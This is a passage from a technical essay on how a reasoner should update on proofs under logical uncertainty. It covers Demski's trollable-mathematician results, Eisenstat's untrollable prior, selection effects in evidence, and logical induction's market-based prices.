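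The bottom stays the same because all the implications are true if x is false. As n grows, the top falls towards the probability that x and all the theorems of PA are true together. Under a computable prior this probability is zero, for the same reason that a program with random bits has no chance of printing a complete and consistent set of truth values for PA. So the odds on x go to zero, although each step may be small. The troll doesn't need to know anything about the reasoner's prior, and succeeds even if the reasoner is a much more powerful computer that is good at guessing which theorem comes next.

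Demski had heard of a related result, called "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell", that any computable reasoner trying to predict mathematics accumulates an unlimited penalty under the logarithmic score. The penalty for the first n theorems, scoring each one just before the reasoner learns it, is −ln P(y₁ ∧ … ∧ yₙ), which grows without limit as n increases. The reasoner therefore keeps encountering theorems that surprise it. If the theorems have nothing to do with x, these surprises would normally affect x and ¬x alike. By adding "if x" to each theorem, the troll makes them all count against x.

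### Conditioning on provability

A GLS reasoner learns □(x→t) instead of x→t. If x is false, x→t is true but need not be provable, so learning that it is provable could be evidence against ¬x as well as against x. A proof of x→t is guaranteed only if x is refutable, since a refutable sentence provably implies everything. Demski therefore works with ◊x, short for ¬□¬x, which means "x is not refutable".

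The troll needs a theorem y with P(□(x→y) | ◊x) ≤ 1/2. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise this probability would again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. It would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every refutable sentence c, because ¬c is a theorem and x cannot provably imply both c and ¬c unless x is refutable. When the reasoner learns □(x→y), this rules out at least half of the probability on ◊x and none of the probability on ¬◊x, so the odds on ◊x at least halve.

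Demski's own proof is less direct and contains a mistake. His lemma says that some theorem y has P(◊y | ◊x) ≤ 1/2. To prove it, he uses the fact that □¬c implies ◊¬c, which makes ◊¬c at least as probable as □¬c, but he applies the inequality in the wrong direction. The lemma fails for a reasoner that expects PA to leave most sentences undecided, since such a reasoner can give ◊y a probability above 1/2 for every theorem y. The theorem doesn't need the lemma, because the direct argument about □(x→y) can replace it.

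Two corollaries say which sentences the troll can move:

- In GLS, x implies ◊x, so x is never more probable than ◊x. The troll can push x as low as it likes if the reasoner is unsure whether PA refutes x.
- By applying the same trick to ¬x, the troll can push x as high as it likes if the reasoner is unsure whether PA proves x.

This gives the troll slightly less freedom than Garrabrant's version, in which it can raise or lower the probability of any sentence x that the reasoner is unsure of. Paris and Harrington's statement R shows the difference. Once a GLS reasoner has learned that R implies the consistency of PA, it rules out a proof of R in PA, so the troll can no longer use this method to raise the probability of R. The troll can still lower that probability while the reasoner thinks PA might refute R.

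The reasoner also ends up with odder beliefs than in Garrabrant's version. Suppose that it starts out unsure whether PA proves x, refutes x or does neither, and that each theorem the troll picks has probability 1/2 in the cases where it isn't guaranteed.

| | PA proves x | PA does neither | PA refutes x |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After 10 theorems of the form x→y | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
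| After 20 more of the form ¬x→y | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

If x is undecidable, the middle column is correct, but both kinds of theorem count as evidence against it. The reasoner changes its mind about whether PA proves or disproves x, while becoming increasingly certain that PA does one or the other.

### Never settling down

Demski shows that waiting until the reasoner has seen enough theorems doesn't solve the problem either. Whatever sequence of theorems the reasoner learns, even one that includes every theorem of PA, there are some sentences for which it never rules out either that PA proves them or that PA refutes them. Otherwise, one could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting for the reasoner to rule out one of the two, which no algorithm can do. The reasoner would never rule out the provability of a theorem, since it gives no theorem probability zero and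 "t is provable" is itself a theorem whenever t is.

The troll inserts extra theorems into this sequence. At the nth interruption, it takes the first n sentences that are still open in both directions and pushes the probability of each below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. The probability of every sentence that stays open in both directions repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

Demski asks whether a reasoner's beliefs about undecidable sentences matter, since no proof in PA can show them wrong. But the troll can also mislead the reasoner about sentences that PA does settle. Suppose the googolth digit of pi is odd and the reasoner starts by giving this probability 1/2. After ten of Garrabrant's steps, it gives "odd" a probability of less than 0.001 and will pay $999 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the digit is even. A proof that the digit is odd would correct the mistake, but computing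 the digit may take longer than anyone can wait.

Demski found the result concerning but "not yet totally damning" for naturalistic updates. In Garrabrant's version, the problem appears when a reasoner with computable probabilities learns theorems by conditioning on them, which shows that GLS is not the cause.

### Misleading oneself

If the reasoner has already proved a theorem when the troll presents it, the troll's report doesn't change its beliefs. A fast enough reasoner could therefore protect itself by proving theorems first, as long as the troll doesn't influence what the reasoner tries to prove next. Demski finds little comfort in this, because he worries less about outsiders than about the reasoner's own theorem prover. The troll stands for a prover that finds proofs in an unfortunate order. A prover that found many implications x→y long before it proved any of the y's would lower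 the probability of x just as the troll does.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2017), in *Bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, raises the same worry with an example without a troll. Suppose you give each of several statements a probability of 0.7 and treat them as independent, then notice that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on. Conditioning on these implications raises the probability of the last statement to 0.95 for three statements, 0.99 for five and 0.99988 for ten. Such chains are easy to find. For example, "California will be a US state in 2100" implies "The US will exist in 2100".

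The starting probabilities affect how extreme the result is. If each statement starts at 1/2, the last of n statements ends at n/(n+1), which is only 0.91 for ten statements. The result is also partly due to the prior, which treats the two statements about California and the US as unrelated. Nobody really regards them that way, and nostalgebraist admits that the prior doesn't reflect what we believe at any time. The broader worry is that even if logical facts arrive in a fair order, many that favour the same conclusion will sometimes arrive together by chance, unless something about the order discourages it.

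A commenter on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggested that if the prover always follows x→y with ¬x→y, the probability of x would fluctuate within a certain range instead of converging. The two theorems together are equivalent to y, so each pair multiplies the odds on x by P(y | x)/P(y | ¬x). Under the coin-toss prior, with a new y each time, this ratio is 1, so the probability of x alternates between 1/2 and 1/3, as the commenter expected.

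In general, though, the rule isn't enough. Let y be the sentence x→t, where t is one of the troll's theorems. Then "x implies y" is equivalent to x→t, and "¬x implies y" is a tautology. A prover could follow the rule exactly and still halve the odds on x with every pair. The commenter also asked what conditions on the prover would keep the probability of an unprovable statement within a range narrower than 0 to 1. Nobody appears to have found such conditions for the priors Demski was considering.

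Demski wrote in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* that it was not known whether any order of proofs leads to convergence. In principle, at least one does. If a reasoner learns the theorems one by one, its successive probabilities for a sentence x all lie between 0 and 1, so some infinite subsequence of them converges. We can instead present the theorems in batches that end at the points in that subsequence, with each batch joined by "and" into one long theorem. The reasoner then skips the probabilities in between, so its probability for x converges. A standard argument shows that one can choose batches that work for every sentence at once.

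This doesn't help in practice, because choosing the batches requires knowing where the probabilities will cluster, and the argument gives no program for computing that. The reasoner needs an order that its own prover can follow. Demski hoped that a broad class of orders would be safe, but did not prove it. A later prior by Sam Eisenstat, presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, avoids the need for a good order by changing what the reasoner conditions on when it sees a proof.

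## Does it help to ask why this proof was shown?

A visitor to a ball pit thinks that either 80% or 20% of the balls are red, and that the two are equally likely. Someone shows her three red balls. If they picked the balls at random, the odds that the pit is mostly red are now 64 to 1. If they searched the pit for red balls, the odds are still even, because they could have found three in either case.

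In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski reports that someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this comparison when they discussed his result that selectively showing a reasoner genuine theorems can push its beliefs up and down without limit. A reasoner that expected to see mostly evidence against x would not need to lower its confidence in x when that evidence arrived. Demski did not yet know how to build this into a prior.

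### One theorem from two sources

Suppose x and y are unrelated sentences, each of which PA either proves or disproves, and the reasoner gives each a probability of 1/2. The reasoner then receives a correct proof of x→y. A neutral source would have tossed a coin to choose between x→y and x→¬y, tried to prove the one it chose, and reported the proof only if it found one. A troll would have worked out which of y and ¬y is a theorem and put "if x, then" in front of it.

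| Case | Before | Chance that the neutral source shows x→y | Chance that the troll shows x→y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x true, y false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x false, y true | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x false, y false | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| P(x) after the report | | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A report from the neutral source halves the odds on x, as ordinary conditioning on x→y would. A report from the troll leaves them unchanged, because the troll would have been equally likely to show this theorem if x were false. In effect, the reasoner learns from the troll's report that y is true.

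The neutral source meets a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random, and the troll does not. The condition holds when an announcement is equally likely in every case that it leaves open. *Updating Probabilities* (Grunwald and Halpern, 2003) uses this condition to explain puzzles such as Monty Hall, in which a host who knows where the prize is opens a door that hides a goat. Conditioning only on the announced fact gives the right answer when the condition holds, but the paper shows that it holds rather infrequently.

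*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example that shows why. Someone rolls a die and announces either "at most 4" or "at least 3". If the result is 3 or 4, both are true, and they choose at random. Suppose the die is fair and you hear "at most 4". Conditioning on that gives 3 a probability of 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/6, since half of the 3s would have led to the other announcement. No way of choosing between the announcements could meet the condition, because a 1 always leads to "at most 4" and a 6 always leads to "at least 3", so a 3 would have to lead to both every time.

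*Robust Probability Updating* attributes the problem to a set of possibilities that leaves out how the speaker chooses what to say, not to conditioning itself. The problem arises only when the possible announcements overlap. Theorems overlap all the time, since many are true in the same case and a source has to choose which one to show.

Someone who is told a proposition also learns that they were told that one rather than another, a point *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* credits to a 1985 paper by Glenn Shafer. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a salesman with a box that might contain a diamond. He may say only true things about the box but need not say everything he knows, so his silence can also be evidence. Similarly, if a source proves x→y₁, x→y₂ and x→y₃ but never mentions whether the y's are true, the reasoner has some reason to suspect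 that the source is hiding proofs of them.

Even a slight suspicion that the source is the troll helps. Suppose the reasoner sees ten theorems of the form x→y, with a new y each time. If it is sure that the source is neutral, its probability for x falls to 0.001. If it initially gave the troll a probability of 1/2, its probability for x falls only to 0.33. If it initially gave the troll 1%, its probability for x falls to 0.011 and stays above 0.0099 however many more such theorems arrive.

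Large swings in belief should also increase the suspicion. Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, calculates the maximum probability that a Bayesian can assign in advance to its belief swinging back and forth by a given amount a given number of times. Since its present belief must equal the average of its possible future beliefs, a reasoner at 1% can assign at most a 1 in 99 chance to reaching 99%, and the same limit applies to the way back. Three round trips therefore have a chance of at most about 1 in 940 billion. A reasoner that had initially assigned a one in a billion chance to meeting a troll that produces such swings would by then be almost certain that it had met one.

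### Predicting what the troll will say

These calculations depend on knowing why the troll shows a theorem. Demski considered a different defence, in which the reasoner still conditions on the theorem or its provability but becomes good at predicting which theorem comes next. The reasoner's belief in x hardly changes when it sees a theorem it expected. If its predictions improved fast enough, the total change might stay finite, and the probability of x would never go to zero.

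Demski's argument about the troll that lists every theorem rules this out for any computable coherent prior. He sees three exceptions. The reasoner's beliefs can be uncomputable or incoherent, or it can be so cautious in prediction that its confidence in an unbroken pattern never approaches certainty. Modelling the troll's sequence therefore doesn't stabilize the beliefs of a reasoner that conditions only on the theorems.

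### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that does make them stable, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It works as follows:

1. Draw sentences as the Demski prior does, from a distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance, but test them only for propositional consistency.
2. Treat the first sentence kept as the first thing the source says, the second as the next thing it says, and so on forever.
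3. Let P(φ) be the chance that the source says φ at some point.
4. When the nth proof arrives and it is a proof of s, condition on the event "the nth sentence said is s".

In the earlier example, the sentences A, ¬A, B, ¬B and A→B were each drawn with probability 1/5. Conditioning on the *truth* of A→B lowered the probability of A from 0.442 to 0.356. Conditioning instead on A→B being the *first sentence drawn* keeps only the runs that began with it, where A has probability 3/8, or 0.375.

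This is also the probability of A when A→B is an axiom. In general, once the first n statements are fixed, the rest of the process is the same as a fresh run with those statements as axioms. So conditioning on a statement having been said has the same effect as adding it to the base theory, and the two-update problem disappears. Garrabrant's theorem about conditional probability still applies to this prior, because it concerns conditioning on a sentence being true, which still gives 0.356.

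The same example shows why a troll has limited power. However many statements the source has made, it may say A next unless they already refute A, and the chance of that is at least μ(A) = 1/5. It may also say ¬A next, with a chance of at least 1/5. So A stays between 1/5 and 4/5 until the statements settle it. For any sentence ψ that they have not settled,

μ(ψ) ≤ P(ψ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬ψ).

As an example of this limit, suppose A, ten unrelated sentences B₁ to B₁₀, and the negations of all eleven each have a weight of about 1/22. The implications A→B₁, A→B₂ and so on have just enough weight that the source could produce them. The troll now presents these implications one at a time.

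| Implications shown | P(A), conditioning on their truth | P(A), conditioning on their having been said |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Each implication halves the odds on A in the middle column, but in the last column the first multiplies them by 0.6 and the tenth by 0.9. If A is false, the implication A→B is certain to be true, but it is never certain that the source will say it next, so the troll loses most of its power to lower the odds on A.

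A program can calculate these probabilities to any accuracy, because it can test propositional consistency and the chance that a run has not yet settled ψ falls by at least a fixed proportion with every draw.

### Do the beliefs settle down?

Demski argues that the belief also can't move back and forth forever within these limits. The argument below uses a simpler version of his main step, given by a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

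Choose a sentence ψ and a small number ε. Since the weights in μ add up to 1, some finite set Φ of sentences, including ψ, contains all but μ(ψ) × ε/2 of the total. If μ(ψ) is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, everything outside Φ has a combined weight of less than 0.0005. Now let the process run on from whatever the source has said so far. The chance that it draws ψ before it draws anything outside Φ is more than

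μ(ψ) / (μ(ψ) + μ(ψ) × ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε/2) > 1 − ε/2.

In those runs, the process settles ψ using only sentences in Φ. The source's statements then affect the outcome only by ruling out combinations of truth values for Φ. There are finitely many combinations, and one that has been ruled out never becomes possible again, so at some point the source has ruled out every combination it ever will. From then on, P(ψ) varies by less than ε. Since this works for every ε, P(ψ) converges.

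The argument doesn't depend on the order of the statements, so it holds even if a troll chooses the order, as long as the statements don't contradict each other in propositional logic. The limit is also the same for every order, because if the whole set of statements rules out a combination, some finite part of the set already does, and every order eventually includes all of that part. If the statements include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent relative to PA. No program can compute that limit, although a program can compute the reasoner's beliefs at every stage.

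Each time a troll changes P(ψ) by ε or more, it must rule out at least one combination, so it can make fewer than 2ᵏ such changes, where k is the number of sentences in Φ. For any realistic language, 2ᵏ is enormous, and nobody can generally tell when the last such change has happened.

### Most sentences get little protection

The weights in μ must add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. The rest have limits within 0.01 of 0 and 1. If μ halves with every extra bit of length, the lower limit for a 100-bit sentence is about 2^(−100), which is useless in practice. A troll can also push a probability close to its limit. In the example with ten implications, the probability of A fell to 0.09, about twice A's weight.

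The uneven protection is especially odd for a series such as φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), .... The cases may be alike in every way that matters, and PA may prove them all by the same method, but μ can give only a few of them enough weight to protect them well. One can reply that convergence doesn't depend on the size of the weight. A troll can mislead the reasoner badly about φ(1,000), but it can't keep changing the reasoner's mind forever.

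The prior also captures very little about the troll. A reasoner that has heard only implications against A for a year still expects the next sentence to be a random draw from μ. It is like a visitor to the ball pit who assumes the next ball will be random no matter how many red ones someone has picked out for her. Eisenstat's reasoner accounts for the source's selection with one assumption, which it never revises.

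### Learning which rules the source follows

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* replaces the single test of propositional consistency with a growing pool of tests, which are the random accept-or-reject programs mentioned earlier. One test might reject any list that breaks a particular law of logic. Another might reject any list that contains both "machine t printed φ" and ¬φ. A reasoner that comes to rely on this second test has learned to trust machine t.

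At each step, the process draws a new program and adds it to the pool if it accepts every sentence stated so far. It then draws a sentence φ and checks whether each program accepts φ or ¬φ as the next sentence. It permanently removes any program that takes too long or rejects both. If some of the remaining programs accept only φ and others accept only ¬φ, the process chooses between the two at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs on each side, and removes the programs on the other side. For example, if programs with a total weight of 0.03 accept only φ and programs with a total weight of 0.01 accept only ¬φ, the process chooses φ with probability 3/4. An unweighted coin toss would get half of these disagreements wrong forever. With weights, programs that express true rules remain in the pool after every real theorem, while competing programs gradually disappear.

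This reasoner can be unsure about a complicated tautology, unlike one with the GLS prior. But it loses the fixed lower limit, because φ can be drawn and still lose to ¬φ if nearly all the weight in the pool is against φ.

A later note suggests that if a long-standing rule ends up rejecting both φ and ¬φ, the process could stop and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. According to the note, a program can still approximate the result in a known time, though only with very loose bounds. The essay leaves open how to combine all this with predicting what the source will say. The process must settle φ fairly soon, but a reasoner may have good reason to think the source won't mention φ for an astronomically long time.

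### Trusting a speaker who lists theorems

In 2020, Demski gave an argument that limits how far any such extension can go. It concerns a listener whose beliefs are coherent and who hears a speaker make one claim after another. Demski makes two assumptions about the listener:

- It believes that the speaker is honest, so P(X | the speaker claims X) = 1 for any claim X that it thinks the speaker might make.
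- It gives some initial probability to every hypothesis about the speaker's claims that an efficient program can express.

One of these hypotheses is that the speaker will list all the theorems of PA, and nothing else, in the order a certain program finds them. If the speaker does this, the listener's confidence in the hypothesis can rise above 1/2 after finitely many claims. At that point, the listener gives each theorem a probability above 1/2 of being claimed eventually. Since the listener believes the speaker, it must also give each theorem a probability above 1/2 of being true, and each refutable sentence one below 1/2. A program that computed the listener's beliefs would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

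So no computer can implement such a listener exactly, however much time it has. One objection is that the problem has little to do with honesty and arises because the listener is supposed to know already everything that a never-ending program will print. Demski replied that Bayesian belief doesn't allow for consequences the listener hasn't worked out yet, because if a hypothesis implies a claim, the claim has probability 1 given the hypothesis from the start. He agreed that, as research, the argument is better seen as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn.

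Eisenstat's reasoner believes everything the source says, but it avoids the contradiction because its only hypothesis is that the source draws sentences at random from μ. The version with a pool of tests also avoids it. A program that accepted only one exact next sentence would reject both φ and ¬φ for almost any φ drawn, and the process would remove it.

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a response to Demski's argument, gives an everyday example. Many news sources are split between two camps, and each camp selects what it reports to persuade the reader. She doesn't know how reliable any source is, and whichever camp convinces her will make most of its own sources look believable and most of the other camp's look unreliable, so she can't judge the sources one at a time. With 40 sources that are each either reliable or not, there are about a trillion combinations to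 compare, more than she could work through.

### The same rule for every source

A reasoner can use the same rule for every source by conditioning on the full event that *this source produced this proof*. The same theorem can then change the reasoner's beliefs differently, depending on how the source works.

In Christiano's scenario, asking why the proof was shown does not excuse the stronger reasoner. When someone asks the machine about φ(3), it reports either φ(3) or ¬φ(3). These reports are mutually exclusive, so conditioning on φ(3) is correct. The same is true of a prover that works through the cases in a fixed order and settles each one. In the original toy model, five cases that hold should raise the probability of the general statement H from 0.1 to 0.78, whether the results come from the machine or the prover.

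Suppose instead that a friend who wants to persuade the reasoner of H checks the first twenty cases and sends proofs of five, chosen at random from those that hold. Even if H is false, there is a more than 99% chance that at least five of the twenty hold, so his proofs should leave the reasoner's probability for H at about 0.1.

Eisenstat's reasoner treats the machine, its own prover and the friend the same way. In the earlier example with a general statement and five cases, it gives H a probability of 1/2 after all five cases have been said, whoever said them, whereas conditioning on their truth gave 0.91. If a sixth case is still open, the reasoner gives that case a probability of 5/8, and would still do so after a million confirmed cases. The friend therefore can't mislead it much by choosing which cases to show, but it also learns very little from the machine.

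## Does a reasoner need to update on proofs by Bayes' rule at all?

The remedies so far still use conditioning but change either the prior or the event that the reasoner conditions on. Logical induction, the main alternative, has no separate rule for updating on a proof. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and ask whether anyone could get rich by trading against them.

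### Beliefs as prices

For each sentence φ there is a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it must buy or sell these shares on that day. The definition uses three more terms:

- A deductive process is a program that releases more and more theorems. It might, for example, release on day n every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
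- A trader is a program that places orders each day, based on the prices up to and including that day. The time it takes to work out its strategy for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A world is an assignment of truth values to all sentences. It is plausible on day n if it obeys propositional logic and makes every theorem released so far true.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded across all plausible worlds and days, but its possible gains are not. The market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

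Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process releases this theorem, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. The most it could ever have lost is what it spent before the release.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves φ∨ψ but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once φ∨ψ is released, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

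The most important traders look for patterns. Let prg be a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this in general. Running the program gives a PA proof of each case, but the proofs soon take too long to find. If the price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is 80 cents for every new n, a trader can buy one share, wait years for the proof, collect 20 cents and start again. It never risks more than 80 cents, and its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore price these sentences close to $1 before their proofs are found.

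### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a market for any deductive process. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down their orders so that no copy can lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
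3. It adds up all the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. It searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The combined order cannot gain more than $1 in total, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If a single trader could exploit the market, the combined order would too, so no trader can.

Step 4 works only because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. For example, if two traders trade φ at price p, one might order 3 × (0.9 − p) shares and the other 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their orders cancel at p = 0.775. With many traders and sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. Without continuity, they might not exist. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells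 it otherwise makes money at any price.

No step of the algorithm conditions on anything, and only step 2 uses the deductive process. A new theorem rules out some plausible worlds, which changes what the traders' holdings could be worth and how much they can still bet. If the second trader above ran out of money, the price of φ would rise to 0.9. Traders can also look up theorems themselves, if they can do it quickly enough.

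### Convergence without conditioning

Many good properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs usually describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

A logical inductor's price for every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 25 cents and rising above 75 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. This argument doesn't depend on the order in which theorems arrive, so a troll cannot keep the inductor's beliefs moving forever. Even a troll that chooses each theorem after seeing the latest prices fails if it is a program, because the troll and the market together are then a program that releases theorems, and prices converge for every such program.

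The troll may still be able to move the price up and down many times. Suppose the trader that buys at 25 cents and sells at 75 is number 20 on the list and has a budget of $1. The bounds in the proof limit its profit only to 3 × 2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million, which allows more than 12 million round trips at 50 cents each.

The limiting prices are also coherent relative to PA, because traders would exploit any lasting violation of the probability laws. They are never 0 or 1 for a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove, which Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. If the price of such a sentence fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It would spend at most $1, but there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares pay out.

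The example of prg illustrates a theorem called provability induction. If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. *Inductive Coherence* derived this property from rules about mutually exclusive sentences, and the criterion for logical induction implies those rules too. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The theorem also shows how a reasoner can come to trust a speaker who lists theorems. Demski's argument that no computer can fully trust such a speaker applies to listeners whose beliefs are coherent at every moment, but a logical inductor's beliefs are coherent only in the limit.

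### Two ways to add a sentence

Suppose a logical inductor over PA learns φ, which PA neither proves nor disproves. It can condition on φ by dividing each day's probability of ψ∧φ by that day's probability of φ, for any sentence ψ. It can also add φ to the deductive process and rerun the algorithm from the first day.

Both methods produce a logical inductor over PA plus φ. For the first, this is a theorem called closure under conditioning, and it is surprising because prices on a given day can be badly incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that on day 17 prices φ∧ψ at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. They cap such ratios at 1, and the theorem still holds. It also holds for infinite lists of axioms if the reasoner conditions on one more axiom each day. A reasoner can therefore start with no axioms and condition on all of PA. With the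 simple coin-toss prior, this would require dividing by zero.

However, the two methods need not give the same prices on any particular day. According to another theorem, a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price on day 23 to zero. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain prices on any single day, and two logical inductors could differ that day by far more than the two updates did in the five-sentence example.

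In the long run, the two methods must agree on every sentence that PA plus φ proves or refutes. If PA plus φ neither proves nor refutes ψ, the theorems guarantee only that each method's limiting prices are coherent and that its limiting price for ψ is strictly between 0 and 1. The two prices of ψ may therefore differ forever, so logical induction does not remove the two-update problem.

The same is true when φ is already a theorem of PA and only the time at which the reasoner learns it varies. The price of φ goes to 1 either way, so conditioning on φ eventually changes nothing. But learning φ early can change which traders make money, and the criterion doesn't require the prices of undecidable sentences to return to what they would otherwise have been.

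### What happens to Christiano's two reasoners?

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of the deductive process as a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. A proof has the same effect on prices whoever submitted it. If the machine's reports go into the same database, φ(3) is added in the same way whether the reasoner proved it or the machine computed it.

Christiano's paradox also depends on whether proved cases raise the price of the general statement H. The stronger reasoner in the toy model starts with H at 0.10 and keeps it there if it proves the first five cases. Suppose it does this for a long series of similar general statements, and all five cases hold 12.8% of the time, as the model predicts. A trader sells one share of each H at 10 cents and buys it back once the five cases are settled.

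| Outcome | Frequency | Trader's profit if H stays at 10 cents | Trader's profit if H rises to 78 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases hold | 12.8% | 0 | −68 cents |
| At least one case fails | 87.2% | +10 cents | +10 cents |
| Average | | +8.7 cents | 0 |

If H stays at 10 cents, the trader never loses on a completed trade and gains 8.7 cents on average. It limits its risk by holding one position at a time, and so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep treating proofs this way.

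The prices can change in two ways to stop the trader. The price of H can rise to 78 cents after the proofs, as it would under conditioning, or it can start at 1.3 cents and rise to 10 cents. Either way, proving the five cases multiplies the price of H by almost eight, so proofs support generalisations even though the reasoner never conditions on them.

This is an instance of the "no expected net update" theorem. For any efficient list of sentences, today's price approaches the price that the reasoner expects at a chosen later date. A related theorem extends this to the part of the expectation that comes from outcomes where later prices meet some condition, such as the market having accepted all five cases. The reasoner therefore meets an approximate version of Skyrms's requirement, which the stronger reasoner failed, that a reasoner regard its coming change of belief as a learning experience.

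The theorems concern long series, though, so they don't guarantee that five proofs will raise the price of the single H that Christiano's reasoners consider, or that a reasoner with more computing power will have the better price on a given day. The wait for good prices can also be longer than any program can predict. If a program could compute a day after which each theorem's price will stay above a given level, we could use it to decide which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that.

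In Christiano's scenario PA cannot prove H, so non-dogmatism keeps H's price below $1 forever, however many of its cases hold. For example, a logical inductor comes to price "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" close to $1 by day n, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the price of "PA is consistent" stays strictly between $0 and $1. There is also a lower limit on the price, but it halves with every extra bit needed to describe the sentence, so a complicated H could still be priced near $0.

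Haim Gaifman proposed the natural requirement that a reasoner approach certainty in H as it sees all the cases. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can meet it and also be coherent in the limit. They call their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### The case against conditioning

Richard Jeffrey's "radical probabilism" is the view that people can rationally change their beliefs without conditioning on something learned for certain. Demski defends this view and considers logical uncertainty the strongest reason to accept it.

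To condition, a reasoner must identify the proposition it has learned and use how likely that proposition was under each hypothesis. A logical inductor instead sets its prices where traders' orders balance. Suppose only 80% of the sentences it priced at 90 cents have turned out true. Some traders will then sell at 90 cents, while others will respond to other patterns, and the new price will reflect all of their orders. The inductor had no prior probability for a proposition that summed up these influences.

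Once a reasoner has changed its probabilities, we can always describe the change as conditioning. If its probability for φ goes from 0.5 to 0.8, we can invent a proposition that was four times as likely if φ is true as if it is false, and say that the reasoner learned it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a similar device called virtual evidence. But Bayes' rule doesn't help us calculate the new probability here, because we had to know the 0.8 to choose the factor of four. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished construction, in which a reasoner conditions on a list of its new beliefs, has the same limitation.

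A Bayesian can reply that ordinary examples of uncertain evidence don't need this trick. If a neighbour phones to say she thinks she heard your burglar alarm, you can condition on the phone call, and you only need to estimate how likely she is to call if the alarm rang and if it didn't. This reply is less convincing for proofs, because the reasoner would need probabilities for everything its own thinking might turn up. The same difficulty arises if a wartime enemy sends you true, checkable information about where its troops are. Its reasons for sending the information matter, but you may have no sensible probabilities for those reasons and no fair sample of past messages to estimate them from.

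Another argument for conditioning is that it gives the best expected predictions as judged by the prior. Demski answers that this matters less if the prior may be bad, and a reasoner can discover that its prior is bad just by thinking. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when the truth is not among the hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds on the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. A fair coin will sooner or later be ten heads ahead, making the odds about 1,000 to 1 for the first hypothesis, and later ten tails ahead, making them about 1,000 to 1 for the second. The Bayesian keeps changing its mind forever, even without a troll choosing what evidence it sees.

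A logical inductor avoids this. If every sentence in a series is provable or refutable, and no efficient method of selecting some of them can distinguish their truth values from fair coin tosses, the inductor's prices for the sentences approach 50 cents. It doesn't need a hypothesis that the sentences behave like coin tosses, because traders would profit from any other price.

### The case from reflective consistency

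The opposing argument is that a reasoner that expects to depart from conditioning will want to change itself. David Lewis devised a standard version, published by Paul Teller in 1973, in which a bookmaker can guarantee a win against such a reasoner.

Take the stronger reasoner again. It now gives H a probability of 0.78 if the five cases hold, but it will give H only 0.10 after proving them. The bookmaker offers three trades, each of which the reasoner considers fair at the time:

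- Today the reasoner pays 78 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. It gets its money back if any of the five cases fails.
- Today it also pays 4.4 cents for a ticket that pays 34 cents if all five cases hold.
- If they do hold, it later sells the first ticket back for 10 cents.

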